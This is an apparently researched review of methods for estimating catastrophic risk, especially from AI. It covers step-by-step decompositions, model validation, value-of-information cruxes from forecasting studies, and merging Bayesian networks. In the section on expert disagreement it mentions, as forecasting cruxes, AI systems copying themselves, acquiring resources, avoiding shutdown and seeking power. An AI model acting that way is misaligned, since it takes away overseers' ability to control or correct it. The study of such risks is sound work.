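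P(catastrophe) = 0.65 × (0.32 × 0.247 + 0.48 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.03) = 7.1%

The two-point increase is about what Carlsmith suggested adding. The extra routes would account for half of the total only if the average risk along them were nearly 12%. Carlsmith doubts that they add that much risk, because almost every scenario for this kind of disaster involves strong incentives and a hard technical problem.

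Failing to update enough on the earlier steps can cause a larger error. Suppose that humanity is equally likely to be careless or careful about AI. In the careless world, the third, fourth and fifth steps have probabilities of 70%, 90% and 70%. In the careful world, they have probabilities of 10%, 40% and 10%. The averages are 40%, 65% and 40%, the same as the numbers in Carlsmith's table. But most of the worlds that get past the third step are careless ones, so the correct conditional probabilities for the fourth and fifth steps are 84% and 66%. The total is then 11%, more than twice the original. Carlsmith did try to make each estimate conditional on the earlier steps, but we can't tell from the numbers whether he succeeded.

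Putting the AND gate on survival changes the estimate most. Soares's example gives a 77.5% chance of catastrophe if survival needs all three conditions. If humanity also has a 40% chance of surviving when at least one condition is missing, the chance of catastrophe falls to 46.5%. Some of the gap between these figures and Carlsmith's comes from different beliefs about how hard the problem is. But someone could easily find both sets of inputs plausible separately, even though they can't both be right, because the chances of catastrophe and survival must add up to 100%. Building both maps, as Martin and colleagues suggested, reveals the contradiction, and the analyst then has to decide which inputs to change.

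*Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* brings the same charge against a blogger who reached an optimistic conclusion by dividing the case for AI doom into five stages. To support the charge, a critic has to identify an unnecessary stage or a conditional probability that is too low.

### How the methods compare

The review by Beard and colleagues rated ten ways of quantifying existential risk. The criteria were rigour, the handling of uncertainty, accessibility to the small teams that do this work, and usefulness for policy and communication. Five of the ten are especially relevant here:

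| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Simple models and extrapolation | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |
| Structured elicitation, such as Delphi | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |

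Beard and colleagues found that no single method was best overall. The top three were Bayesian networks, structured elicitation and adapting large existing models (such as climate models), but all three are hard for a small team to use. They advise choosing a method to suit the purpose and the resources available, and think researchers should use structured elicitation much more.

The ratings favour decomposition over bare opinion, but they are informal judgements about the methods and don't show that Bayesian networks give more accurate answers. Beard and colleagues were also less sure of their ratings for the usefulness of fault trees and Bayesian networks. A model that isn't faithful or detailed enough could mislead decision-makers and give them false confidence.

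Showing the arithmetic doesn't make the inputs objective. Martin Hellman reportedly selected evidence for his four-step estimate of the risk of nuclear war to avoid seeming alarmist, and did so openly. A reader who saw only the final number would have had no reason to suspect this.

### Validation without outcomes

The models that Jackson and colleagues discussed at their 2026 workshop are meant to anticipate AI catastrophes that have never happened, so there are no outcomes to check them against, as an insurer can check a flood model against floods. Nobody can show that such a model is valid without the outcomes it is meant to help prevent. Participants didn't resolve this problem, but they suggested several partial tests.

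One way to check a model is to test individual nodes. Suppose a model assumes that access to an AI raises a novice's chance of completing one step of a cyberattack from 10% to 30%. Researchers can give the AI to a random half of a group of volunteers and count how many in each half succeed. If the rates are 10% without the AI and 15% with it, the analyst should lower the estimate. This is probably the best available test, because its results can show that the model is wrong. But it doesn't test the model's upper layers. If trials confirm nine of the ten numbers in a chain and the tenth should be 1% instead of 10%, the total is still ten times too high.

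Analysts can also backtest the lower nodes by checking whether the model would have predicted past incidents. Jackson and colleagues report that this is hard even for cybercrime, because damage estimates vary widely between sources and public records of software vulnerabilities usually don't note whether AI was involved. As more attackers use AI, attacks without it will also be harder to observe, and researchers will lose the baseline for measuring what AI adds.

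Success in forecasting the lower nodes may not carry over to the top of the map. Beard and colleagues note that superforecasters' advantage shrank significantly for events more than 12 months away. They couldn't tell whether this was a weakness of the forecasters or a general limit on prediction.

Sensitivity analysis, which varies one input at a time, can be done without outcome data. If the total changes a lot across an input's plausible range, readers know not to trust a single figure. But this tests only the factors on the map. Someone using the shortened car tree could have varied every number on it without discovering that the battery was missing.

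A related test is whether the factors keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the inputs. Jackson and colleagues suggest using Shapley values, which divide a change in the result among the inputs that caused it. Suppose AI doubles the number of attackers and triples their success rate, so that yearly damage rises from $10 million to $60 million. If the number of attackers rises first, it adds $10 million and the higher success rate then adds $40 million. In the other order, the success rate adds $20 million and the attackers add $30 million. The Shapley value is the average over both orders, so attackers account for $20 million of the increase and the success rate for $30 million. If the ranking stays the same across experts, the model is at least internally coherent, though all the experts could still be overlooking the same thing.

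Comparing several models helps for the same reason and has the same weakness. Jackson and colleagues cite weather forecasting, where weighting models by their predictive skill and averaging them has produced well-calibrated forecasts. Meteorologists can measure this skill by checking forecasts against the weather, but researchers on catastrophe have no comparable record of outcomes, so they have to choose the weights by judgement.

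How much validation a model needs depends on its purpose. Models that cover only some scenarios tend to give a lower bound on the risk, which may be good enough for comparing two safeguards. Showing that a system is safe requires an upper bound, which a model that leaves out scenarios can't provide. Jackson and colleagues also want modellers to list their assumptions, with the evidence for each, so that they can revise the model when an assumption fails instead of waiting for a scheduled review.

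### Numbers and words

Some people conclude that it is better not to give numbers for such uncertain events. A figure like 5.1% looks like a measurement, and people may repeat it without its caveats. It can also distract from the reasons behind it. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* recommends discussing ideas, with probability as a tool, instead of arguing about whether someone's final number is right.

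Carlsmith shares some of these worries and admits that the six steps are too vague for a prediction market, but thinks that rough numbers communicate a view better than a phrase like "significant risk" and make it easier to disagree productively. People who refuse to give a probability still have to act as if the event were more or less likely. A government that spends nothing on a danger, for example, is treating it as negligible.

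Words can mislead at least as badly. In 1951, American intelligence analysts reported a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who had helped produce the report, later asked colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, a disagreement they hadn't noticed when they approved the wording.

This is a strong argument for giving numbers, but not for giving them to a decimal place. Beard and colleagues recommend following the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reports how likely something is separately from its confidence in that judgement. In this format, "about 5%, with very low confidence" would describe Carlsmith's original estimate better than 5.1%.

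## Which parts of the map are most worth researching?

A finished map of a catastrophe may contain a hundred uncertain numbers, and few teams can research more than a handful. Even the node that could change the overall probability most may be a poor subject for research, if the answer that would change it that much is very unlikely.

### Sensitivity and information

The sensitivity of the target to a node is how far the target moves when the node's probability moves. For a yes-or-no crux C and a catastrophe U, the law of total probability gives

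sensitivity = P(U | C) − P(U | not C)

The value of information also counts how likely each answer is. Suppose an analyst puts the probability of catastrophe at 5% and has the money to investigate one of two cruxes:

| | Crux A | Crux B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is yes | 20% | 1% |
| Probability of catastrophe after a yes | 17% | 50% |
| Probability of catastrophe after a no | 2% | about 4.5% |
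| Sensitivity | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Information | 0.042 bits | 0.012 bits |

The total is three times as sensitive to B as to A, so an error of one percentage point in B's probability changes the total three times as much as the same error in A's. But A provides more than three times as much information as B does.

The measure in the last row is mutual information. It compares the analyst's belief after each answer with the belief now, and averages over the answers:

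I(C; U) = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

where

D(q, p) = q × log₂(q / p) + (1 − q) × log₂((1 − q) / (1 − p))

D is zero if the belief stays the same and grows as the belief moves further from where it started. For crux A, D is 0.138 after a yes and 0.018 after a no, so the information is 0.2 × 0.138 + 0.8 × 0.018, or 0.042 bits. (One bit is what someone learns from the toss of a fair coin.) For crux B, D is 1.198 after a yes but only 0.0003 after a no. The analyst would learn almost nine times as much from a yes to B as from a yes to A, but a yes to B is a twentieth as likely, and the analyst would learn almost nothing from a no to B.

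Another useful measure is the share of the total risk that lies in worlds where the answer is yes. This share is 68% for A (0.20 × 0.17 / 0.05) and 10% for B.

The factor of three depends on the measure. If the analyst instead calculates how many percentage points the estimate would move on average, A scores 4.8 and B scores 0.9, a ratio of more than five. Mutual information gives more weight to large jumps.

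People could game the score by choosing a crux that overlaps with the target, such as "the catastrophe happens, and it happens on a Tuesday", so *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rules out such cruxes.

All of this depends on the probability of a yes, which may be badly wrong. *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025), an article from Vox, reports that the tournament's experts were all wrong. If crux B had a 10% chance of a yes and everything else about it stayed the same, the probability of catastrophe would be 9.1% and B would carry 0.099 bits, more than twice what A carries in the table. High sensitivity is a reason to check a node's probability before dismissing the node as unlikely.

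A node worth researching may not be worth acting on. If A causes catastrophes, preventing it cuts the risk from 5% to 2%, while preventing B cuts it only to about 4.5%. But suppose A is instead a panel of virologists concluding that a cheap extinction-level pathogen is feasible. Their conclusion would be very informative, but stopping the panel from meeting would make nobody safer. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes judging policies by how many percentage points of risk each removes per dollar. It uses percentage points instead of proportions because halving a risk of 1 in 1,000 does more good than halving a risk of 1 in 100,000.

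### Conditional trees

Karger and colleagues also proposed finding good cruxes with conditional trees, which are simple Bayesian networks that lead from events people can check within a few years to a distant outcome such as nuclear war. The best questions strike a balance between how likely an event is and how much it would change the estimate. They give the example of a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo, which would make nuclear extinction look far more likely but has a tiny chance of happening. A naval skirmish in the South China Sea is much more likely but would barely change the estimate.

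Their suggested score, the evidence ratio, is the gap between forecasters' average estimates after a yes and after a no, divided by how much the forecasters disagree after each answer. This favours questions whose answers would bring forecasters closer to agreement. But it leaves out the chance of a yes, so if the disagreement were the same for both cruxes in the table, B would score three times as high as A.

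The Forecasting Research Institute used mutual information when it tried the idea on AI. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that had at least a 10% chance and would change that estimate a lot. Most interviews lasted about an hour, and the team offered $1,000 for the best questions.

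The team turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and later about 20 minutes on each question in a shortlist. They estimated how likely the answer was to be yes, and how likely extinction would be if it was. For comparison, they did the same for popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold Markets.

McCaslin and colleagues report each score as a percentage of the most anyone could learn, which is what an oracle would reveal by saying whether the extinction will happen. Without this adjustment, people who are already nearly certain would always produce low scores. On this scale crux A scores about 15% and crux B about 4%. Most of the real questions scored much lower:

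| Question | Where it came from | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050, and experts think the world's response has not reduced the risk | Interviews | 6.34% |
| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of bank accounts, voting, travel or similar | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
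| OpenAI announces by mid-2027 that it has solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence | Forecasting sites | 0.28% |
| An AI passes a particular version of the Turing test before 2030 | Forecasting sites | 0.27% |

Among questions due to be answered by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average as the popular ones (p = .025). For questions due between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but this was not statistically significant.

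The ninefold difference probably overstates the method's advantage. The questions from the forecasting sites were chosen for their popularity, and nobody had written them to be informative about extinction. Most of the interview questions in the comparison had already been through a first round that favoured high scores, and its judges included the same eight superforecasters. A fairer comparison would be with questions that a few people wrote in an afternoon while trying to make them informative. The first round wasn't very reliable either, since it had eliminated the question that ended up with the highest score.

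With so few forecasters, one person can also make a question look good. The question about AI shutting people out of bank accounts and voting gets most of its score from a single superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. That person's score was 25%, while the other seven averaged about 0.5%. Like crux B, the event is unlikely and would raise the forecast enormously, but it scores well because it accounts for half of that forecaster's total probability of extinction.

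McCaslin and colleagues also surveyed 11 experts who were much more worried about AI. Their top question was whether, by 2070, there would still be no AI that was both highly capable and apparently aligned. It scored 14.7% with them and 0.37% with the superforecasters. The experts' scores averaged 0.63% for questions due to be answered by 2030 and 5.9% for later ones, so the questions they scored highest mostly won't be answered for decades.

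Scores for separate questions can't be added up, because one answer may make another redundant. Seven of the superforecasters therefore estimated the risk of extinction for all 16 combinations of answers to four top questions. On average, they put the risk at about 11 times their current estimate if all four answers were bad, and at about a third of that estimate if all four were good.

The process took a lot of work, and McCaslin and colleagues recommend writing only one or two questions per interview. They also suggest using language models. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* provides a little evidence for this from a session at a 2023 forecasting event. Participants rated cruxes without knowing whether a person or a specially trained GPT-3.5 had written them, and on average found the model's more informative. The test was very small, but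 GPT-3.5 is now a very old model, and newer ones may do better.

### Why one answer rarely settles a disagreement

In 2023, the institute also asked people who disagreed about AI to look for cruxes together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes eight weeks of reading, discussion and video calls between 11 "concerned" participants, all experts, and 11 "sceptics", mostly superforecasters. Over the project, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% among the concerned participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics.

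The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about whether researchers would learn to align AI, while the sceptics' were about lethal new technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Research that answered one camp's questions would therefore often leave the other's views unchanged. Both camps cared, however, whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

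There is a mathematical reason to expect small numbers. Each person's current estimate is already an average of what they would believe after each answer. Suppose one person puts the risk at 20% and another at 2%, and both think a crux is equally likely to resolve yes or no. A yes would move them to 30% and 3%, and a no to 10% and 1%. The gap between them is 18 points now, and it would become 27 or 9, which also averages 18. If two people agree on how likely each answer is, no crux can shrink the gap between them on average.

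A crux is most useful when people agree on what each answer would mean but disagree on which answer is more likely. If two people both put the risk at 20% after a yes and zero after a no, but one gives yes a 90% chance and the other gives it 10%, their current risk estimates are 18% and 2%. Once they learn the answer, they will agree on either 20% or zero.

The two camps had few disagreements of that kind about events before 2030. They also largely agreed that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, which they gave a chance of about 90%. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups gave fairly similar chances, 40% and 30%, of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years. The part of the map most in need of work may therefore be the steps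 between very capable AI and AI that controls events.

A list of cruxes can also miss a disagreement about structure. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the concerned group began the account of its own position with the claim that survival requires many things to go right, while the sceptics left that claim out when they described the concerned group's position. The disagreement is about whether to put the AND gate on catastrophe or on survival, and no forecasting question about 2030 would resolve it.

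*Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, by Rosenberg and Karger, is a journal version of the project, published in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. The institute has also set up a panel that surveys AI experts repeatedly. In the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the panel, a reader asked for more attention to cruxes and less to numerical estimates. The reply was that the two are closely related, because a good crux has a high value of information. The harder test will come in 2030, when people will know the answers to many of the questions and can check whether the forecasters change their minds as much as they said they would.

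### The doom debate tree

The 2026 AI Safety Camp project built its tree of the doom debate partly so that people could find their own cruxes. Below the two splits described earlier (whether AI makes the danger more likely, and whether most of the danger comes from a single AI), the tree splits on whether that AI has an internal model of the danger and, if so, whether it expects the danger to happen.

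A simple missile detection system that a government trusts to order retaliation could start a war without understanding what war is, and an AI that does understand might still start one by mistake. The project's members say they had hardly considered mistakes by otherwise well-aligned AI until they had to fill in that branch of the map, and they now think such mistakes are considerably more likely than they had thought.

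The website's sensitivity analysis shows how fast the total changes as the user changes each number. Its crux analysis compares two people by replacing one person's number with the other's, one node at a time, and showing how far the total moves. In the project's example, A thinks danger from several AIs would lead to catastrophe 10% of the time and B thinks 15%. If A accepted B's figure, A's total would move 2.2 percentage points towards B's. If B accepted A's, B's total would move 2.4 points towards A's, a different amount because the rest of their numbers differ.

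Agreeing about one node can also widen people's disagreement about the total probability. Suppose a catastrophe needs two steps. One person gives them 90% and 20%, for a total of 18%, and the other gives them 10% and 60%, for a total of 6%. If the first person is persuaded that the second step has a 60% chance, their total rises to 54%, and the gap grows from 12 percentage points to 48. The first person was more pessimistic overall but more optimistic about the second step, so the differences on the two steps had partly cancelled out.

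Users can also enter a range for each number and see how much the range of the total would shrink if that number's range were narrower. This approximates the value of information better than the sensitivity analysis does, because a node with a high sensitivity may already have a narrow range.

None of these tools can rank a node that isn't in the tree, and several commenters thought the tree had the wrong nodes. Besides the missing questions about treaties and the speed of progress, they objected to the last two branch points. One considered it basically irrelevant whether an AI has a model of the catastrophe, and another couldn't see how either question would help with a forecast. A third wanted to treat misaligned superintelligence and specialised AI as separate risks. A member of the project replied that people use "AI" even for systems as simple as the chess computer Deep Blue, so the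 tree has to distinguish between kinds of AI somehow. They added that any shared structure will contain parts that some people find essential and others find meaningless.

People can at least use the tree to check the complaint that some questions are irrelevant. If someone gives the same probability of catastrophe on both sides of a branch, the split doesn't affect their estimate and they can collapse it. Missing questions are a more serious problem, and they are harder to fix when people divide the world into different factors.

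### Research that could change a decision

Even a very informative answer may be useless to someone who would do the same thing whatever the answer was. One of the sceptics in the 2023 project wrote that governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as to a 25% chance. For a government that took this view, research into which figure was right would have no practical value.

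For the oil prospector, the value of information was the difference it made to expected profit. Doing the same sum for a catastrophe means putting a price on it, which is awkward because published values for preventing a global catastrophe range from $10 billion to infinity. Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, avoids the problem by asking how much risk reduction each dollar buys. (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk.) Research is worth paying for up to the point where the reduction per dollar, with the research included in the bill, falls to what it would have been without research. This gives

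value of research = E[cost before × (reduction after / reduction before) − cost after]

where "before" and "after" refer to the best option without and with the research, and the reduction is the cut in the yearly probability of catastrophe.

Suppose a government must choose between two options that cost $10 billion each. Food reserves would cut the yearly risk of catastrophe by 2 in a million. A new asteroid defence has an even chance of cutting it by 3 in a million or not at all, an average of 1.5, so the government would choose food reserves. If research could show whether the defence works, the government would build it half the time and buy food reserves otherwise, for an average cut of 2.5 in a million. Food reserves cost $5 billion for each 1 in a million of risk they remove, so at that rate the extra 0.5 makes the research worth $2.5 billion. If the defence could cut the risk by at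 most 1.9 in a million, the government would buy food reserves whatever the researchers found, and the research would be worth nothing to it.

Barrett's example compares tracking and deflecting asteroids, at $7.5 billion, with storing a year's food for everyone on Earth, at $1.8 trillion. The dangers considered are bright asteroids, dark comets that are hard to see coming, and nuclear war. If the analysis leaves out nuclear war, asteroid tracking is almost certain to be more cost-effective. If it includes nuclear war, food reserves are about 2.5 times as cost-effective on average, because they help after a war as well as after an impact, but there is still a 20% chance that tracking is better. Barrett puts the value of perfect information at $400 million without nuclear war and $2 billion with it.

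The $400 million is surprisingly high, given that the chance that food reserves are the better buy in that version is only one in a thousand. Barrett says the formula can give research a positive value even if the best option is expected to stay the same, as long as the research reduces uncertainty enough. Under the usual definition, information that can't change a decision is worth nothing, so both figures are safer to treat as illustrations, which is how Barrett presents them. Barrett also describes the models as very simple and not based on the latest astronomy.

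The method also assumes a fixed threshold for what counts as a catastrophe, no limit on the budget, and a single decision maker who wants to reduce the total risk. In reality, each decision maker can fund only some of the options. A space agency, for example, can pay for telescopes but not for grain. The value of perfect information is also only an upper limit on the value of a real study, since no study will remove all the uncertainty about nuclear war.

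Adding one danger to the analysis reversed the choice between telescopes and food. A team that mapped only asteroids and comets, however thoroughly, would have recommended the wrong purchase, judged by the wider map. Barrett therefore suggests starting with rough ranges for all the major risks and the main ways to reduce them, calculating which uncertainties matter most to the decision, and adding detail there before repeating the calculation.

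## How can two overlapping maps be merged?

Two teams that map the same catastrophe will usually draw many of the same factors, but each will include some that the other left out, and they will disagree about some links and numbers. To merge the maps, an analyst decides which nodes correspond, then which links to draw, and then which probabilities to use. The order matters because the analyst can't compare two links without knowing that they join the same factors, or fill in a node's probability table without knowing its parents.

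### Matching the nodes

Two people can divide the world into different factors even if they expect much the same events. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* gives the example of two forecasters, Arjun and Bernice. Arjun uses a single factor, "institutional competence", for every crisis, while Bernice uses a separate factor for how effective the government is in each one. Arjun may therefore think two questions are redundant when Bernice thinks both are essential.

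Someone who put all their factors into one map could count the same weakness twice. Suppose weak institutions have a strength of 0.2 as a cause of catastrophe in a noisy-OR gate, which assumes that causes act independently. If the map lists them once as "low institutional competence" and again as "ineffective government", the gate gives

1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36

instead of 0.2. With a third name it would give 0.49. A reviewer who checked each node separately would find nothing wrong, because 0.2 is a reasonable strength for each of them.

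Replacing Bernice's factors with Arjun's would also be a mistake if governments can handle a pandemic well and a food crisis badly. The post suggests asking each person to forecast with the other's tree. Suppose both give the government a 20% chance of failing in a pandemic and a 20% chance of failing in a food crisis. Given failure in the pandemic, Arjun puts the chance of failure in the food crisis at 65%, while Bernice keeps it at 20%. They agree about each crisis but disagree about how closely the two are connected, so Arjun puts the chance of both failures at 13% and Bernice puts it at 4%.

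One map can represent both views if institutional competence becomes a parent of Bernice's two nodes. If competence has a 20% chance of being low, failure rates of 80% when it is low and 5% when it is not reproduce Arjun's figures, and a rate of 20% in both cases reproduces Bernice's. With the structure settled, they can argue about the rates.

Different things can also have the same name. One team might define nuclear war as any nuclear attack by one state on another, and give it a 20% chance before 2100. Another might mean only an all-out exchange, and give a 50% chance of collapse if that happens. An analyst who joined the maps at "nuclear war" would multiply these figures and get a 10% chance of collapse by this route. If only one nuclear war in ten becomes an all-out exchange, the right figure is 1%, plus whatever risk the smaller wars bring. To catch this error, the analyst can ask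 whether either event could happen without the other. If so, they need separate nodes, even if one is a special case of the other.

Most methods for merging links assume that the maps already have identical nodes, so someone has to match the nodes by hand first. Jackson and colleagues suggest teams could make their models easier to compare by building them from shared parts, such as a common list of the steps in an attack. They point to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods used in cyberattacks, as a starting point. They say nothing equivalent exists for biological weapons, harmful manipulation or loss of control over AI.

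### Reconciling the links

Suppose two teams have agreed on three nodes but not on the arrows:

- First team: tension → war → collapse
- Second team: war → tension → collapse

The simplest way to merge the maps is to keep every link that either team drew. But the result has arrows in both directions between tension and war, and a Bayesian network can't contain a cycle.

The analyst can remove the cycle by fixing an order for the nodes, such as tension, war, collapse, and reversing any arrow that goes against it. Here, only the second team's arrow from war to tension goes against the order. Reversing it turns the second team's map into tension → war and tension → collapse, which can represent exactly the same beliefs as before. Adding the first team's arrow from war to collapse then produces a valid network in which every pair of nodes is linked.

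The merged map keeps only the independences that both teams accept, and here there are none. The first team thinks that knowing the level of tension wouldn't help predict collapse if you already knew whether there was a war, while the second thinks that knowing about war wouldn't help if you already knew the level of tension. Each team's map needed five probabilities, but the merged one needs seven, as many as an analyst would need without a diagram.

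Reversing an arrow can make a larger map grow much more, because the analyst must also give each of the two nodes the other's parents. Otherwise, the new network might imply independences that the old one did not. Suppose the second team had also drawn arrows to war from an arms race and a false alarm, and an arrow to tension from an economic crisis. Reversing war → tension would then add three links, and the two nodes together would need 24 probabilities instead of 8.

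The reversed arrow also loses its causal meaning. Suppose the second team gives war a 10% chance, and gives high tension a 90% chance if there is a war and a 20% chance if there isn't. By Bayes' theorem, the chance of war is then 33% if tension is high and 1.4% if it is low. A diplomat who read the new arrow as a cause would expect ending the tension to cut the risk of war from 10% to 1.4%, but in the second team's view the risk would stay at 10%.

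Before reversing any links, the analyst should ask whether the two teams mean the same thing by "tension". The first might mean the hostility that leads to a war, and the second the hostility that remains after one. In that case the map needs two tension nodes with different dates. It then has the chain tension before → war → tension after → collapse, plus the first team's link from war to collapse, and contains no cycle. The teams seemed to disagree about links only because two different nodes had been treated as the same one. If both teams mean a continuing feedback between tension and war, the map needs copies of both nodes for successive periods, as with the arms race.

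### No single best fusion

Combining several networks into one is called fusion. Matzkevich and Abramson give an algorithm for it in *The Topological Fusion of Bayes Nets* (2013, first published in 1992). The algorithm starts with the nodes of both maps and the links of one, then adds the other map's links one by one. It adds a link unchanged if the link agrees with the order of the nodes so far; otherwise, it reverses the link and deals with any extra links this creates. It orders the reversals so that none creates a new cycle. The result is always a valid network, but Matzkevich and Abramson don't claim it is the only or best one.

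The result depends on the order of the nodes, and large maps have too many orders to try them all. Three nodes have 6 possible orders, eight have 40,320, and twenty have more than two billion billion. In *Some Complexity Considerations in the Combination of Belief Networks* (2013, originally 1993), Matzkevich and Abramson show that most of the tasks involved in finding a good fusion are NP-hard, so no known method stays fast in every case as the maps grow. One such task is finding the smallest set of arrows whose reversal would remove all the cycles. Matzkevich and Abramson recommend rules of thumb instead, but these can mislead. In one of their examples, a reversal that adds two links appears to destroy fewer independences than a reversal that adds only one.

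Peña (2011), in *Finding Consensus Bayesian Network Structures*, defines the best fusion as the network that needs the fewest probabilities while including only independences that hold in every original map. Finding it is also NP-hard. There can be several best networks that represent different independences, so two teams could merge the same maps correctly and publish different results. Peña also found errors in two procedures by Matzkevich and Abramson for rearranging a map to fit a chosen order, and corrected them.

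The difficulty of computing the order with the fewest links often matters less for a map of a catastrophe, because many of the events have a natural order in time. Using that order also preserves the causal meaning of the arrows, whereas software that searches for the fewest links may put effects before causes.

### Leaving out unpopular links

Strict fusion, which keeps every dependence that appears in any map, can give one contributor far too much influence. Torrijos, Gámez and colleagues (2025), in *Genetic Algorithms for Tractable Bayesian Network Fusion via Pre-Fusion Edge Pruning*, describe a case with 99 identical simple maps and one dense map full of false links. The strict fusion is essentially a copy of the dense map. They propose instead finding the network with the smallest average distance from all the originals, subject to a limit on its complexity. To measure the distance between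 two maps, they join any two parents of the same node, ignore the directions of the arrows, and count the links that appear in only one of the maps. The strict fusion averages 5.94 links from the originals, while their consensus averages 0.06 because it matches the 99 simple maps exactly.

This is a sensible defence against a careless or malicious contributor. But a link that appears in only one map out of a hundred might come from the group's only virologist, and people tend to overlook routes to a disaster that nobody has drawn for them. It is therefore worth talking to whoever drew the link before deleting it.

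A second paper by the same group shows what a consensus gives up. Torrijos, Puerta and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Greedy Algorithm for Scalable Bayesian Network Fusion via Minimum Cut Analysis*, begin with a strict fusion and then remove its least important links. Their worked example has three maps with four unnamed variables. Calling these crisis, war, trade halt and famine gives the following maps:

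- First: crisis → war → trade halt → famine
- Second: crisis → war, crisis → trade halt, war → famine
- Third: crisis → war, trade halt → war, war → famine

Strict fusion never adds an independence that a contributor rejects, but it can drop one that every contributor accepts. In all three maps, once we know whether there was a war, knowing whether there was a crisis doesn't change the probability of famine. Strict fusion with the order crisis, trade halt, war, famine loses this independence and produces a map with five of the six possible links.

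The algorithm then scores each link by how well the original maps support it. For the link from trade halt to famine, it treats the war as known, removes it from each map, and counts how many links someone would have to cut to separate trade halt from famine. The count is one in the first map and zero in the other two, where no route remains, so the average is 0.33. Every other link scores at least 0.67. With a threshold of 0.5, the algorithm deletes only the link from trade halt to famine, which restores the shared independence.

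The new map also makes trade halt and famine independent for someone who knows whether war has occurred. The same is true in the second and third maps, but in the first map, famine results only from a trade halt. If the first map is right, an agency that relied on the consensus would underestimate the value of keeping trade open.

Torrijos and colleagues tested the method in three ways, with mixed results. They first merged 10 to 100 randomly altered copies of an artificial network. The method recovered the original structure, apart from small errors when the network had only ten nodes. They then altered and merged copies of real networks in the same way. This time the consensus was close to the altered copies but not to the original, and for every network but one, a graph with no links was closer to the original than the consensus was. They blame the random alterations for destroying too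 much of the structure, although the same procedure had done little harm to the artificial networks.

In the last test, a standard learning algorithm built each map from its own sample of 5,000 cases from the same real network. The consensus was usually closer to the true network than the average input map was, and about as complex. Picking the threshold that brought the consensus closest to the input maps also worked well, and it doesn't require knowing the true network. These results are encouraging for hospitals that want to combine what they have learned without sharing patients' records. They are weaker evidence that merging would improve maps of catastrophe, because the people who draw them have no samples of 5,000 cases and have often read the same papers, so their errors are less likely to cancel out.

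A simple vote on each link can also work when the errors are independent. Córdoba-Sánchez, Bielza and Larrañaga (2018), in *Towards Gaussian Bayesian Network Fusion*, tested this on only one artificial network, which had seven links. They learned one map from each of eight small samples and kept the links that appeared in at least a set number of maps. Requiring three, four or five votes recovered the true network exactly, though only two of the eight maps were correct on their own. Requiring one vote added eight false links, and requiring six or more lost a true one.

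### When majorities go in circles

Voting has a problem that better data can't fix, which is that a majority can vote for a cycle even though no individual believes in one. Bradley, Dietrich and List (2014), in *Aggregating Causal Judgments*, imagine an aid agency that asks three experts about the causes of famine. All three think that rainfall affects crop yields. They disagree about the rest:

- Expert 1: crop yields → famine → political conflict
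- Expert 2: famine → political conflict → crop yields
- Expert 3: political conflict → crop yields → famine

Two of the three accept that crop yields affect famine, two that famine affects conflict, and two that conflict affects crop yields, so the majority's map is a circle.

Changing the voting rule doesn't remove the problem altogether. Bradley and colleagues prove that for three or more variables, no rule for combining causal maps can meet all four of these conditions:

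- It works for any set of maps without cycles.
- The combined map never has a cycle.
- The decision on each link depends only on what the experts think about that link, and the rule doesn't favour "yes" over "no" or the reverse.
- No expert's map always becomes the combined map.

The theorem is related to Kenneth Arrow's result about combining voters' preferences. An analyst has to give up one of the conditions, and the first is usually the easiest to give up. If the experts agree on the order of events and that causes come before their effects, no cycle can arise under any voting threshold. For example, the aid agency could ask about this year's crop yields and next year's conflict instead of crop yields and conflict in general.

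Requiring more than a simple majority can also prevent cycles. To rule them out with m variables, a link must have the support of more than (m − 1)/m of the experts, which is three quarters for four variables and 90% for ten. If more than three quarters of the experts accepted each link in a four-link cycle, fewer than a quarter would reject any one link, so those who reject at least one of the four couldn't make up the whole group. At least one expert would then accept the entire cycle, which contradicts the assumption that no expert's map has one.

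This threshold is so high that few links meet it. In the famine example, all three experts would have to agree on a link, and they agree only on the one from rainfall to crop yields. The agency's merged map would therefore show no causes of famine. A map with too few links also treats factors as independent when none of the experts thinks they are, so it often gives too low a probability that several protections will fail together.

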